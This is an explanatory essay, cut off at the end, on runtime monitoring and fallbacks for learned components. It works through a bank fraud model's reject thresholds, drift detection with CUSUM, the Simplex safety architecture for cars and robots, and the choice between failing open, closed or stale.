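Engineers can base the threshold for a physical machine on the last moment when a backup controller can still keep it safe. A payment has no such moment, so a bank has to derive its threshold from costs.

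Suppose a wrong decision costs 100 units, and sending the payment to a reviewer who never makes mistakes costs 8. If the model is right with probability p, using it costs 100 × (1 − p) on average. The bank should use the model when

100 × (1 − p) < 8, which means p > 0.92.

C. K. Chow analysed this reject rule in 1970. If an error costs L and a review costs r, the confidence threshold is 1 − r/L. This threshold does not depend on the quality of the model, although a better model exceeds it more often.

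Suppose that approving a fraud costs the bank 100 and declining an honest customer costs it 20. For a payment with fraud score s, approval costs 100 × s on average, a decline costs 20 × (1 − s), and a review still costs 8. The bank should then approve below a score of 0.08, decline above 0.60 and review everything between. The €180 headphones purchase, with its score of 0.03, has an expected approval cost of 3, so the bank approves it without review.

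This reasoning treats the score as a probability, so the model has to be calibrated, meaning that about 92% of the decisions it makes with 92% confidence should be right. If decisions made with 95% confidence are right only 85% of the time, each one costs the bank 15 on average, and the bank should have paid 8 for a review instead.

Because fraud is rare, a bank may train its fraud model on a sample with equal numbers of frauds and honest payments, which can leave the model miscalibrated for live traffic. In that sample, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. In live traffic, where about one payment in 5,000 is fraudulent, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 4,999, or a probability of 0.18%. The reject rule would therefore decline customers who are almost certainly honest. The model still ranks payments correctly, so a test that examines only the ranking will not reveal the problem.

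To check calibration, the bank can group past decisions by stated confidence and count how many were right. With 400 decisions in a group, if the true rate is 92%, the measured rate will usually fall between 89% and 95%. The bank has to wait for chargebacks to learn which decisions were right, and by then the calibration may have changed again.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer errs with probability q, a review costs 8 + 100 × q on average, and the condition for using the model becomes

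p > 0.92 − q.

If the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, the threshold falls to 87%. The relevant q is the reviewer's error rate on the payments they receive, which are likely to be the hard ones. If that rate is 30%, the bank should use the model whenever its confidence exceeds 62%. If the fallback is a free list of rules, the cost of 8 drops out, and the bank should use the model, even when it is unsure, if it is more likely than the rules to be right on that payment.

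### Why most alarms are false

Now suppose that 1,000 of the day's 1,000,000 payments are out of scope for the model, perhaps because they come from a new kind of payment terminal. The bank builds an input gate that detects 95% of such payments and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. It flags

0.95 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 999,000 = 950 + 9,990 = 10,940 payments.

Only 950 of these flags, or 8.7%, are right. The 1% sounds small, but it applies to a group 999 times as large.

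Whether this is acceptable depends on how much it costs to handle each flagged payment. At 8 units each, reviewing all 10,940 costs 87,520. If the model would have been wrong on all 950 out-of-scope payments the gate catches, reviews would save 95,000, so the gate pays for itself only if the model would be wrong on at least 92% of them. This leaves out the few errors that reviewers would find among the other 9,990 payments. At five minutes per payment, the reviews would also take about 114 people working eight-hour shifts. If the bank instead asks the customer for an extra authentication step, at a cost of, say, 0.5 units, the gate pays for itself once the model would be wrong on about 6% of the out-of-scope payments it catches.

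The assumed gate is also very accurate. On average, the image models that Li and colleagues tested in 2025 flagged 5% of familiar inputs and passed over 60% of unfamiliar ones. A gate that performed like this would flag about 50,000 payments, and fewer than 400 of those flags (under 1%) would be correct. Results for payments may differ from those for images, so a bank should measure its gate's error rates before relying on it.

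Requiring two different checks to agree removes fewer false alarms when their errors overlap, as they do in practice. If the errors were independent, two gates of the assumed quality would both flag about 1,000 payments, 90% of them out of scope. The 2025 study combined confidence with distance from the training data, which helped on some models and datasets but gave no clear advantage on others.

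The daily number of flags can be useful to a bank even when most individual flags are wrong. If payments are independent, this number stays within a few hundred of 10,940. If the number of out-of-scope payments doubles to 2,000, the expected number of flags rises by 940, which is more than nine standard deviations. Real traffic varies more than this because of weekends and holidays, so the bank should compare each day with similar ones. It could reasonably take the whole model out of use after a large rise in the total, but not after a single flag.

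### How long does it take to notice a change?

Any trigger that counts events needs a period over which to count them. Suppose a disk model's true mistake rate is 3% and the limit is 5%. If each check covers 100 requests, there is an 8% chance of six or more mistakes, which would trip the trigger. A check every second would produce about five false trips a minute. With 1,000 requests per check, the chance of a false trip falls below one in a thousand, but the trigger needs ten times as many requests before it can react.

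As another remedy, the streaming experiment required several detections in a row. At that 8% rate, three independent checks would all be wrong about once in 2,000 times. The protection is weaker if the checks share data, as overlapping windows do, because one unlucky run of mistakes can affect all three.

Neither method is very good at finding a small, lasting change. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which quality engineers have used since the 1950s, handles this better by adding up small excesses. Each day it calculates

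Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − m − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. Here xₜ is the day's measurement, m is its normal average, and k is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from accumulating. The zero prevents a long good period from building up credit that would hide a later problem.

Suppose the fraud model normally misses 49 frauds a day, with a standard deviation of 7. A common choice is to set k at half a standard deviation (3.5) and h at five standard deviations (35). In the following example, performance worsens slightly on day 3.

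| Day | Missed frauds | Change (missed − 52.5) | Running sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 46 | −6.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 57 | +4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 55 | +2.5 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 60 | +7.5 | 14.5 |
| 6 | 55 | +2.5 | 17.0 |
| 7 | 59 | +6.5 | 23.5 |
| 8 | 58 | +5.5 | 29.0 |
| 9 | 59 | +6.5 | 35.5 (alarm) |

No single day here looks alarming. If the daily counts are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, this CUSUM gives a false alarm about once every 940 days on average. It detects a lasting rise of one standard deviation, from 49 missed frauds a day to 56, after about 10 days. A single-day limit with the same false-alarm rate would be about 70 missed frauds and would take around 52 days to detect that rise. Both would detect a sudden jump to 150 at the first complete count.

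But each day's chargeback count takes a week or more to complete, so the bank would learn of the small rise two to three weeks after it began. A lower h shortens the detection delay but causes more false alarms, and it can't shorten the wait for chargebacks.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a different sequential test, designed for when few labels are available. A second model supplies provisional labels for most of the inputs, and a small number of true labels corrects its bias. The monitor calculates a lower bound on the average error so far and raises an alarm when this bound exceeds the normal error by more than a chosen tolerance. The test limits the probability of any false alarm, however long it runs. In the main experiments this limit is 25%, which many operators would find high.

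One experiment gradually added noise to images, with one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The new monitor, which uses both true and provisional labels, raised its alarm at about step 760. A monitor with only the true labels raised its alarm at about step 800, and one without any labels never raised an alarm during the experiment. In a second test, a language model began to receive harder questions. Its error passed the limit at step 280, and the new monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for true labels alone. The provisional labels shortened the delay in both cases, but most of it remained.

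This test averages over the whole period since deployment, which can hide a recent change. If a model has an error rate of 10% for 1,000 steps and then 20%, the overall average does not reach 15% until another 1,000 steps have passed. CUSUM avoids this by returning to zero during good periods. The averaging test also needs true labels from the traffic the model is handling. If the bank had investigators check payments at random for these labels, they would find about one fraud in every 5,000 checks. The bank would have to check suspicious payments more often and correct for the uneven sampling in its calculations.

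### When may the model return?

Suppose the disk trigger removes the model when its mistake rate rises above 5% and readmits it as soon as the rate falls below that. A model whose true rate is close to 5% will then switch in and out of use repeatedly because of random variation. Hysteresis prevents this by setting a stricter limit for readmission, such as 3% over 1,000 requests. A model with a true rate of 5% has well under a 1% chance of passing that test by luck. A minimum time out of use also prevents rapid switching, even when the measurement is noisy.

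Taking a model out of use also removes some of the evidence about it. Once the LinnOS model no longer decides where requests go, it can't send any to a slow disk, and its measured mistake rate may fall to zero only because it is idle. A rule that readmits the model when the rate falls would then bring it straight back. The check in the example published by Saxena and colleagues turns the model off but never turns it back on. Rotman and colleagues likewise specify when the player should stop using Pensieve but not when it should resume.

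A bank that takes a fraud model out of use should keep it running in shadow mode, so that the bank can later count the frauds that the fallback approved but the model would have declined.

The bank doesn't always have to wait for that count, because the right test depends on why it took the model out of use. If the cause was the switch from cents to euros, engineers can restore the field, score the affected payments again and check that the results look as they did before the error. If fraudsters have found a weakness, a quiet week proves very little, because they may be waiting for the old model to come back. The bank would need a retrained model, which should go through the admission tests as a new candidate. Even after a false trip, the bank would be sensible to return the model to a small share of cards first.

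Strict conditions for return keep the model out longer after every false trip. If the CUSUM above gives one false alarm in 940 days and each is followed by 10 days on the fallback, the bank loses the model about 1% of the time without good cause. With ten independent triggers that have the same false-alarm rate, there is a false trip about every three months and the model is out for nearly a tenth of the time. A bank that wants many signals could have most of them alert an engineer and only a few remove the model automatically.

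Triggers can also interfere with each other. Saxena and colleagues warn that correcting one violation may cause another, making the system oscillate between them. For example, one trigger might remove the fraud model because it declines too many customers. If the fallback rules then send so many payments to review that the queue overflows, another trigger might bring the model back. Hysteresis on each trigger would only slow this cycle. Limiting how often the model can return automatically, say to twice a day, would end it, because a person would then decide whether to bring the model back again.

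## When can switching to a backup controller guarantee safety?

A trigger on the fraud model reacts to losses that the bank has already suffered, or to signs that losses may follow. With a car or a robot, a monitor can sometimes act early enough to guarantee safety, because physics limits how far the machine can move in the next fraction of a second. The monitor can work out whether a backup controller could still prevent an accident, and hand over control before it is too late. Engineers call this runtime assurance, which means guaranteeing a safety property by monitoring an untrusted controller and overriding it in time.

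The best-known design for switching to a backup controller is the Simplex architecture. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi designed it so that factories could replace control software without stopping production (*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, 1995). The usual practice then was to run identical software on several computers and act on the majority's output. If engineers upgraded a minority of the computers, the others outvoted the new version, but if they upgraded a majority, a bug in the new version brought the system down. Simplex instead pairs a new controller that is not fully trusted with a simple, verified one. The method has since spread to flight control and spacecraft, according to *GURU* (2026), which applies it to AI agents in engineering work, and an ASTM standard covers its use in aircraft.

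### The recoverable set

In a Simplex system, the untrusted controller is called the advanced controller, and here it is the learned component. The verified fallback is called the baseline controller. At every step, a decision module acts as the gate by choosing which controller's command reaches the machine.

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777. The normal controller runs complex software that was new with the aircraft. The secondary controller is based on control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise.

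In a Simplex system, those conditions form the recoverable set, R: the states from which the baseline, acting alone, can keep the machine safe from then on. Write s for the machine's state (its position and speed, for example), f(s, a) for the state one step after command a, and β(s) for the command the baseline would give. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define R as the largest set with two properties:

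- R contains no unsafe state.
- If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

A state can be safe now and still lie outside R. For example, a car driving at 20 m/s towards a wall ten metres away is undamaged, but ordinary brakes can't stop it in time.

The decision module therefore uses the advanced controller's command a only if f(s, a) is in R, and otherwise uses β(s).

Safety follows by induction. Suppose the machine starts in R and is still in R at step t. If the decision module accepts the advanced command, it has already checked that the next state is in R. If it rejects the command, the baseline keeps the machine in R by the second property. Either way, the machine is in R at step t + 1. It therefore stays in R at every later step and never reaches an unsafe state, because R contains none.

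This argument holds even if the advanced controller issues commands at random. The decision module only has to check that the machine will still be recoverable after a command, not whether the command is a good one. Sha contrasts this with sorting a list, where a system can run a fast, unverified program, check in a single pass that the result is in order, and fall back on a slow, verified program if the check fails or time runs out. There is often no such test for a steering command.

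### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a learned policy drives a car at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the baseline simply brakes at 5 m/s². The stopping distance from speed v is

d = v² / (2 × 5),

which gives 40 m at 20 m/s. If the switch took effect instantly, the decision module could wait until the obstacle was 40 m away.

Now suppose that the switch takes 0.3 s to take effect and that the policy may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time. The module has to plan for the worst case:

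- In 0.3 s the car covers 20 × 0.3 + ½ × 2 × 0.3² = 6.09 m.
- Its speed rises to 20.6 m/s.
- Braking from that speed takes 20.6² / 10 = 42.44 m.

The switch must therefore happen when the obstacle is about 48.5 m away. The extra 8.5 m comes from assuming nothing about the policy. A competent policy would usually have started braking by itself, and in those cases the early switch is a false trip.

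The threshold also changes with speed. At 10 m/s the same calculation gives 14.3 m, so a module with a fixed limit of 48.5 m would interfere constantly in slow traffic, and at 30 m/s it would switch far too late.

### Returning control and retraining the network

In the original Simplex design, an advanced controller that issued one unrecoverable command stayed off until someone re-enabled it by hand. That suits a faulty upgrade, but a learned controller may make one mistake in an unusual situation and perform well otherwise. Phan and colleagues therefore added a rule for switching back to the learned controller and a module that retrains its network while the baseline controller is in control.

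They tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover needs 0.2 m to stop. The required clearance adds 0.2 m and the sensors' blind spots add 0.01 m, so the decision module switches to the baseline if the next step would leave a full-speed rover less than 0.41 m from an obstacle. It returns control to the network only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. This is hysteresis again, and the 0.4 m gap between the thresholds prevents the network from triggering another switch for at least four steps. Safety doesn't depend on the gap, because the decision module checks every command.

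While the baseline drives, the network runs in shadow mode. The system simulates what each of its commands would have done and uses the result as a training example, with a large penalty for any command that would have left the recoverable set. In 10,000 runs the baseline took over in 456, which produced about 71,000 updates to the network. The researchers then tested the network without any protection from 1,000 starting points:

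| | Before retraining | After about 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unrecoverable command | 100 | 8 |
| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Runs that ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

Another three million steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because so few of them covered the situations that caused trouble. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the improvement may be smaller in unfamiliar surroundings. Eight bad runs in 1,000 would still be far too many for most machines, so the retrained network needs the decision module as much as before.

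A further experiment, on balancing a pendulum, compared two ways of training networks behind a safety gate. Whenever a network in the first group proposed an unrecoverable command, the system substituted the baseline's command and trained the network only on the substitute. Networks in the second group were trained on their own unrecoverable commands, with a penalty attached, although the system never carried those commands out. In tests without protection, the first group produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, while the second group produced none. Networks apparently don't learn to avoid mistakes if the gate corrects every one and the training data record only the corrections.

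Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar, and the pump can't take insulin back, so the baseline stops the pump. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network. The baseline had to take over in 250 of the first 400 runs, but retraining the network eliminated takeovers in the remaining 9,600. A Simplex proof covers only the conditions that engineers specified as unsafe, which here meant only low blood sugar. Stopping the pump does nothing for a patient whose blood sugar is too high, which is also unsafe.

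### Checking the plan instead of the baseline

Proving that a baseline works can be harder than building it. Engineers can calculate a baseline and its recoverable set directly for machines with simple (linear) dynamics, but there is no general method for other machines. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by letting the baseline be unverified as well. Its decision module checks each plan as the machine runs.

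At every step, the advanced controller proposes one command. The baseline adds a sequence of commands that should leave the machine in a condition it can maintain indefinitely, such as standing still. The decision module simulates this whole plan. If the plan is safe throughout, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module discards it and carries out the next command of the stored plan.

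The induction now applies to the stored plan. The machine starts with a safe plan, the module replaces it only with another safe plan, and the rest of a safe plan is still safe after its first command is executed. The machine therefore avoids accidents even if both controllers are wrong at every step.

A decision module that rejected everything would also satisfy this proof. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second result, which they call transparency: if the advanced controller's commands are always recoverable, and the baseline and the decision module find and accept a safe plan whenever one exists, then the advanced controller always stays in charge. Real baselines and modules sometimes miss or reject safe plans, so some false trips remain.

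In one case study, 12 simulated robots crossed a circle while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The module rejected ten plans, all the robots arrived, and the smallest distance between any two was 1.724 units. The other used simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. Its baseline was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system that engineers had mostly analysed with two aircraft.

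| Aircraft | Closest distance with the networks alone | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The aircraft had to stay at least 1,500 ft (about 460 m) apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but pushed the aircraft much further off course than necessary. Black-Box Simplex let them fly closer together because it intervened only to maintain the required distance.

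Whether the 15-aircraft check could run in flight is less clear. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, and the system made a decision every two seconds. On a single processor, two seconds of computing would then cover only about seven seconds of flight for each of 15 aircraft, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. Faster or parallel computing might solve this. If it didn't, the aircraft would still be safe, but they would be following stored plans instead of going where they were meant to go. (The initial plan has each one fly in circles.)

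### Correcting a single action

Switching to a backup controller is abrupt. If a driving policy is going slightly too fast for a bend, the backup takes over the car completely, even though easing off the accelerator might have been enough. Several other methods leave the learned component in control and change only its unsafe commands.

A shield can guarantee safety for systems with a finite number of states and actions, such as a robot on a grid. Engineers write the safety rule in formal logic, and software computes the shield from that rule and a model of the system. The shield replaces any action that would break the rule. Phan and colleagues note that a machine with continuous position and speed first needs a simplified, finite model, and the guarantee depends on that simplification.

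A safety layer makes the smallest change that keeps a measured quantity within its limit. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, train a small network to predict how strongly an action affects that quantity in the current state. If c is the quantity now, C is its limit and g is the predicted effect per unit of action, the layer replaces a proposed action a with

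a* = a − λg, where λ = max(0, (c + g·a − C) / g·g).

Suppose a data centre is at 26.5 °C with a limit of 27 °C, and a learned controller outputs a command to cut cooling by 4 units. Each unit cut raises the temperature by 0.2 °C, so the predicted temperature is 27.3 °C. Then λ = 0.3 / 0.04 = 7.5, and the layer reduces the cut to 4 − 7.5 × 0.2 = 2.5 units, which brings the temperature exactly to the limit.

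In four simulated tasks, each with ten training runs, controllers with this layer never broke a limit, even early in training when their actions were close to random. Penalising the controller for approaching the boundary did not achieve this at any setting the researchers tried. But the researchers also moved the limits inwards to leave room for inertia, and the formula assumes that only one limit matters at a time. The prediction is learned from data, so the results are good experimental evidence but do not prove safety.

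A control barrier function comes closer to one. It is a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. A filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

so that h may fall quickly far from the edge but must stop falling when it reaches zero. For the car, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. At 20 m/s, with α set to 0.5 per second, the condition becomes

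acceleration ≤ (0.5h − 20) / 4.

With the obstacle 80 m away, h is 40 and the filter lets the car hold its speed but not accelerate. If the car were still doing 20 m/s at 60 m, it would have to brake at 2.5 m/s², and at 40 m it would have to brake at the full 5 m/s². Simplex would not intervene until 48.5 m, when it would apply the brakes fully. The filter intervenes earlier and much more gently.

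However, finding a suitable h for a complicated machine with limited brakes or motors remains an open problem. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) list other difficulties in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. The filter usually has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which may take too long or have no solution. For example, if a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², no available command satisfies the condition at 40 m. Near the edge of the safe set, the correction can also switch on and off rapidly and wear out the motors.

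Another option is to blend the two controllers, giving the baseline more weight as danger approaches, but if one steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the average goes into the tree. Jäger and colleagues prefer Simplex for small onboard computers, though they are also proposing a version of it. Their reasoning seems sound where timing is tight. Where engineers have a good h and enough computing power, a filter wastes less of the learned component's ability.

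### Do the assumptions hold on real machines?

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends giving a learned controller authority only while the assumptions behind its safety case hold. But the decision module relies on many of the same assumptions and can't easily detect when they are false.

The most important assumption is the model f that predicts the next state. On the wet road, a decision module that still uses a braking rate of 5 m/s² would switch at 48.5 m as before. The car would then need about 59 m to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s. Every step of the induction is still valid, but it relies on a braking rate that the car can't reach on the wet road.

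Jäger and colleagues measured this effect with a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. The decision module predicted the robot's position and switched to a certified baseline controller if the robot would no longer be recoverable from there. To create faults, the researchers reversed the advanced controller's steering. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, looking one step (0.05 s) ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 m of its path. They then tested the system in a more realistic simulator, with slipping wheels and noisy sensors, and finally on the real robot.

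| Look-ahead | Realistic simulator, gentle curve | Real robot, same curve | Real robot, worst of all circular tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 6.40 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 1.87 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 0.81 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.57 m | 0.68 m |

*Largest distance from the path. The two middle columns cover setups with a single baseline; the last also includes switching between two baselines and tighter curves.*

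A method backed by a proof exceeded its limit by more than ten metres. A longer look-ahead fixed the problem, but the researchers chose its length by experiment, so the guarantee on the real robot is partly empirical. In simulation, 0.5 s appeared to be enough, but the real robot still broke the limit three times at that setting. With a look-ahead of 0.6 s and a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, the robot stayed within 0.41 m on an urban track, with about one brief intervention per run. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only three runs.

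Sensing matters just as much. If the car's sensor overestimates distances by 5%, it shows 48.5 m when the obstacle is 46.2 m away, and in the worst case the car hits it at nearly 5 m/s. Engineers can add a margin for an error of known size, but not for an obstacle that the perception system doesn't detect. If both controllers use the same learned perception, neither will brake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the idea of a backup to perception itself. It notes that copies of a learned component tend to share faults, so different algorithms or different kinds of sensor make better backups.

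The check also has to finish on time for every decision. In over 80,000 decisions on the delivery robot, Jäger and colleagues measured an average time of 0.028 milliseconds and a maximum of 4.13, about 150 times as long. Even the maximum fits easily into the 50 milliseconds available. But a measured maximum doesn't rule out a longer delay later, and they say the timing needs a formal analysis.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, had much less time to spare. Their neural network balanced a pendulum and had to issue a new command every 4 milliseconds. The slowest of 10,000 cycles took 3.98 milliseconds. A separate monitor on the same chip switched to the baseline controller if the network's command was late or the pendulum came too close to falling. The network ran in its own virtual machine so that a crash or cyberattack there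 could not corrupt the monitor.

The monitor built by Nesti and colleagues checked whether the pendulum was recoverable now, but did not predict whether it would still be recoverable after the next command. In principle, one bad command could therefore have put the pendulum in an unrecoverable state. The researchers acknowledge that a guarantee needs this prediction, but they left it out partly to save time and partly because their estimate of the recoverable set was very cautious. No such failure occurred in their experiments. Omitting the prediction is a reasonable engineering judgement for a laboratory pendulum, but it would be harder to defend in an aircraft.

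Finally, the backup controller needs a safe state it can reach. A rover can stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, so Mehmood and colleagues have theirs circle forever, although fuel limits how long a real aircraft can do this. Even for cars, stopping is not always safe, as several road incidents have shown.

### Why fraud scores and free text have no comparable guarantee

Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a general way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other. The bank appears to have the necessary parts, with the fraud model as the advanced controller, the output gate as the decision module, and failing closed as a baseline that never approves a fraud.

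The bank lacks a usable switching condition. Before a car crashes, there is usually a period when braking can still prevent it. Sha and colleagues called such intermediate conditions hazardous states, and the decision module has to act before the machine has passed through them. A single payment has no such stage, so the gate would have to determine before approval whether the payment is fraudulent, which is the model's own task. Checking an approval is therefore as hard as scoring the payment, whereas calculating a car's stopping distance is much easier than driving well. The bank also has no reliable f, because fraudsters change their behaviour in response to its decisions.

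The bank can still make a narrower guarantee, a daily limit on each card's spending without extra authentication, because it knows exactly how much the card has spent today and what the next payment would add. Suppose the limit is €1,000 and the customer buying the €180 headphones has already spent €850. The total would be €1,030, so the gate requires authentication, whatever the model's score. By the same induction as before, no card can exceed the limit, provided that every approval passes through the gate. The limit caps losses but doesn't detect fraud, so with 200 stolen cards the bank could still lose up to €200,000 a day in payments without extra authentication.

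The same problem is worse for free text. A refusal or a fixed message can serve as the baseline, but whether an answer is false or harmful depends on its meaning and on who reads it, and no formula defines the boundary. The checker is therefore usually another learned model with its own errors. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes a gate for changes that AI agents try to make to cloud infrastructure, contrasts shields, which enforce formal constraints on a system's state, with gates that judge meaning, which give only probabilistic assurance and depend on good calibration. A fixed rule can guarantee that an agent never deletes a database, as long as every deletion has to pass through it, but it can't guarantee that the changes it allows are sensible.

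## What should take over when the model is out?

A Simplex backup controller comes with a proof that it can keep the machine safe. A bank that turns off its fraud model has no such proof for any replacement, so it has to choose among imperfect fallbacks. These can be roughly ordered, from options that lose almost nothing to a complete stop.

| Fallback | What it needs | How long it stays valid | How it can fail along with the model |
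|---|---|---|---|
| Last working version, such as yesterday's model | An intact copy and the input definitions that belong to it | Days to weeks | A wrong input field misleads both versions |
| Older or simpler model | Somebody who still maintains it | Weeks | It learned from similar data and misses the same new fraud |
| Fixed rules | A few reliable fields and sensible limits | Months, or less once fraudsters learn the rules | The rules read a field that is also wrong for the model |
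| Reduced service, such as payments up to €50 only | A running total for each card | Hours to days | The totals sit in the database that has just failed |
| Human review | Enough staff, and payments that can wait | Until the queue is full | One event trips the model and fills the queue |
| Safe stop: decline everything | Customers who can pay another way | Minutes to hours | If the bank can't send its declines, the card network decides for it |

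*The periods are rough estimates for the example bank.*

Yesterday's model is the best choice if last night's retraining went wrong. After the switch from cents to euros, though, yesterday's model misreads amounts exactly as today's does, and a rule that looks only at location is better than either. If fraudsters have found a new method, neither model may recognise it, and a temporary spending limit would probably do more good. The bank should therefore choose a fallback according to why the model tripped. When it doesn't know why, a fallback that shares few inputs with the model is the safer guess. (A company that relies on a language model can often switch to another provider's, which raises problems of its own.)

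Parts shared by the model and its fallback can greatly increase the time when neither works. Suppose a bank's fraud model and fallback rules are each unavailable 0.1% of the time. If their outages are independent, the bank has neither for about 32 seconds a year. If one model outage in ten comes from a database that the rules also need, it has neither for about 53 minutes a year, a hundred times as long. After its outages in late 2025, Cloudflare had its teams remove dependencies that their services didn't strictly need while running. A bank might do this by keeping a copy of the rules and card limits on the servers that answer payment requests.

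Each fallback also needs an expiry time. If cardholders report 200 stolen cards a day, a list of blocked cards that is one hour old misses about 8 stolen cards, and one that is ten days old misses 2,000. A fraud model goes out of date more slowly, so the bank could set the model to expire after two weeks and the list after five minutes. When either expires, the system could alert an engineer and move to the next fallback.

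### Comparing a wrong action with no action

Suppose the model fails and the bank has no other way to tell good payments from bad. Let p be the share of payments that are fraudulent, F the cost of approving a fraud and D the cost of declining an honest customer. Failing open costs p × F per payment on average, and failing closed costs (1 − p) × D. Failing open is cheaper when

p < D / (F + D).

With the earlier costs of 100 for an approved fraud and 20 for a wrongly declined customer, failing closed (declining every payment) costs less than failing open (approving every payment) only if the fraud rate is above 20/120, or about 17%. The normal rate is about 0.02%. At that rate, a one-hour outage would cost about 800 units if the system failed open and about 834,000 if it failed closed. Fraudsters would have to add about 8,300 payments in that hour before failing closed cost less.

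That becomes more likely the longer the outage lasts, since fraudsters may notice that the bank is failing open. The answer also depends on the payment. If a fraudulent transfer would cost 9,000 units and a decline still costs 20, the limit falls to about 0.2%. The fraud rate among large transfers to new recipients could easily exceed that, so the bank might fail closed only for those.

Failing stale can avoid most of the drawbacks of failing open and failing closed, but only if the old version works and still suits the current situation. Where possible, Cloudflare's services now keep the last configuration known to work. Where that isn't possible, its teams have decided in advance whether to fail open or closed for each kind of failure, based on whether running with reduced functionality is better than serving no traffic.

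In Cloudflare's example, if its bot detector received a data file that the system couldn't read, the system would reject the file and keep using the old one. If there were no old file, it would let traffic through. That order seems right here, because most of yesterday's bots are still around today, and for most websites a few extra bots do less harm than being offline. A concert ticket seller might disagree, since bots could buy up its stock while the detector was out.

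Like any error policy, this one doesn't catch files that are readable but wrong, so validation and staged release have to. The same order also won't work everywhere. For example, once its list of blocked cards is more than five minutes old, the bank should probably limit the size of payments until a new copy arrives.

### When everything goes to the reviewers

Human reviewers can notice things that no rule covers, but they can handle only a limited number of payments. Suppose the bank has 42 reviewers on duty and each payment takes five minutes. They can clear 504 payments an hour, so the 456 an hour that the input gate diverts in the earlier example would keep them busy about 90% of the time. If the gate diverted 11% more, payments would arrive faster than the reviewers could clear them.

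A full trip sends the reviewers about 41,700 payments an hour. Reviewing them all would take nearly 3,500 people working at once. If the model comes back after an hour, about 41,200 payments are still waiting. The reviewers can clear only 44 of these an hour beyond their normal work, so the backlog would take 39 days to clear.

Most of those payments can't wait anyway. A customer at a till will leave within a minute or two, although a bank might hold a transfer for two hours. If it does, reviewers will reach only the first 1,000 transfers in the queue in time. The bank should decide every later one by rule as soon as it arrives. This is load shedding, or deliberately turning away some work so that the rest gets done. Without it, reviewers who take the oldest payment first would soon spend all their time on payments that have already expired.

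The bank also has to decide which 500 payments to review each hour. If a review costs 8 units and the payment would otherwise go through, the review pays for itself only when the chance of fraud times the possible loss is more than 8. Suppose a simple rule selects the 500 riskiest payments each hour, and they include 4 of the 8 frauds. The chance of fraud among them is 0.8%, so a review is worthwhile only if a fraud would cost more than 1,000 units, ten times the typical amount. During the outage, reviewers should therefore check large, unusual transfers, while rules and spending limits handle the rest.

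Even with a manageable queue, reviewers may do worse than the bank expects. They normally see the model's score next to each payment, and after two years they may have lost some of their ability to judge a payment without it. New staff may never have learned to. During a trip, reviewers also receive different payments from usual and work under more pressure. If their error rate rises from 5% to 15%, the average cost of a review rises from 13 units to 23, using the earlier cost of 100 per error. The bank could help reviewers maintain this skill by hiding the score on, say, one payment in 20 and later comparing their decisions with chargebacks. It could also use the results to estimate the error rate to expect during an outage.

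### What counts as a safe stop on the road?

When a driverless car can't continue its trip, it is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping out of the way of traffic. A vehicle may need to do this even when nothing is wrong with it. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) notes that police may direct a driverless truck onto a detour outside the conditions it was designed for, and the truck may then need to move to a minimal risk condition.

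The robotaxi company Cruise had a ladder of five degraded states, which an investigation report filed by Cruise (2024) with California's utilities regulator sets out:

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Works until the end of its shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot |
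| 3 | A fault that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over at the side of the road and waits for staff |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Uses the backup system to slow gradually and steer away from places such as intersections |
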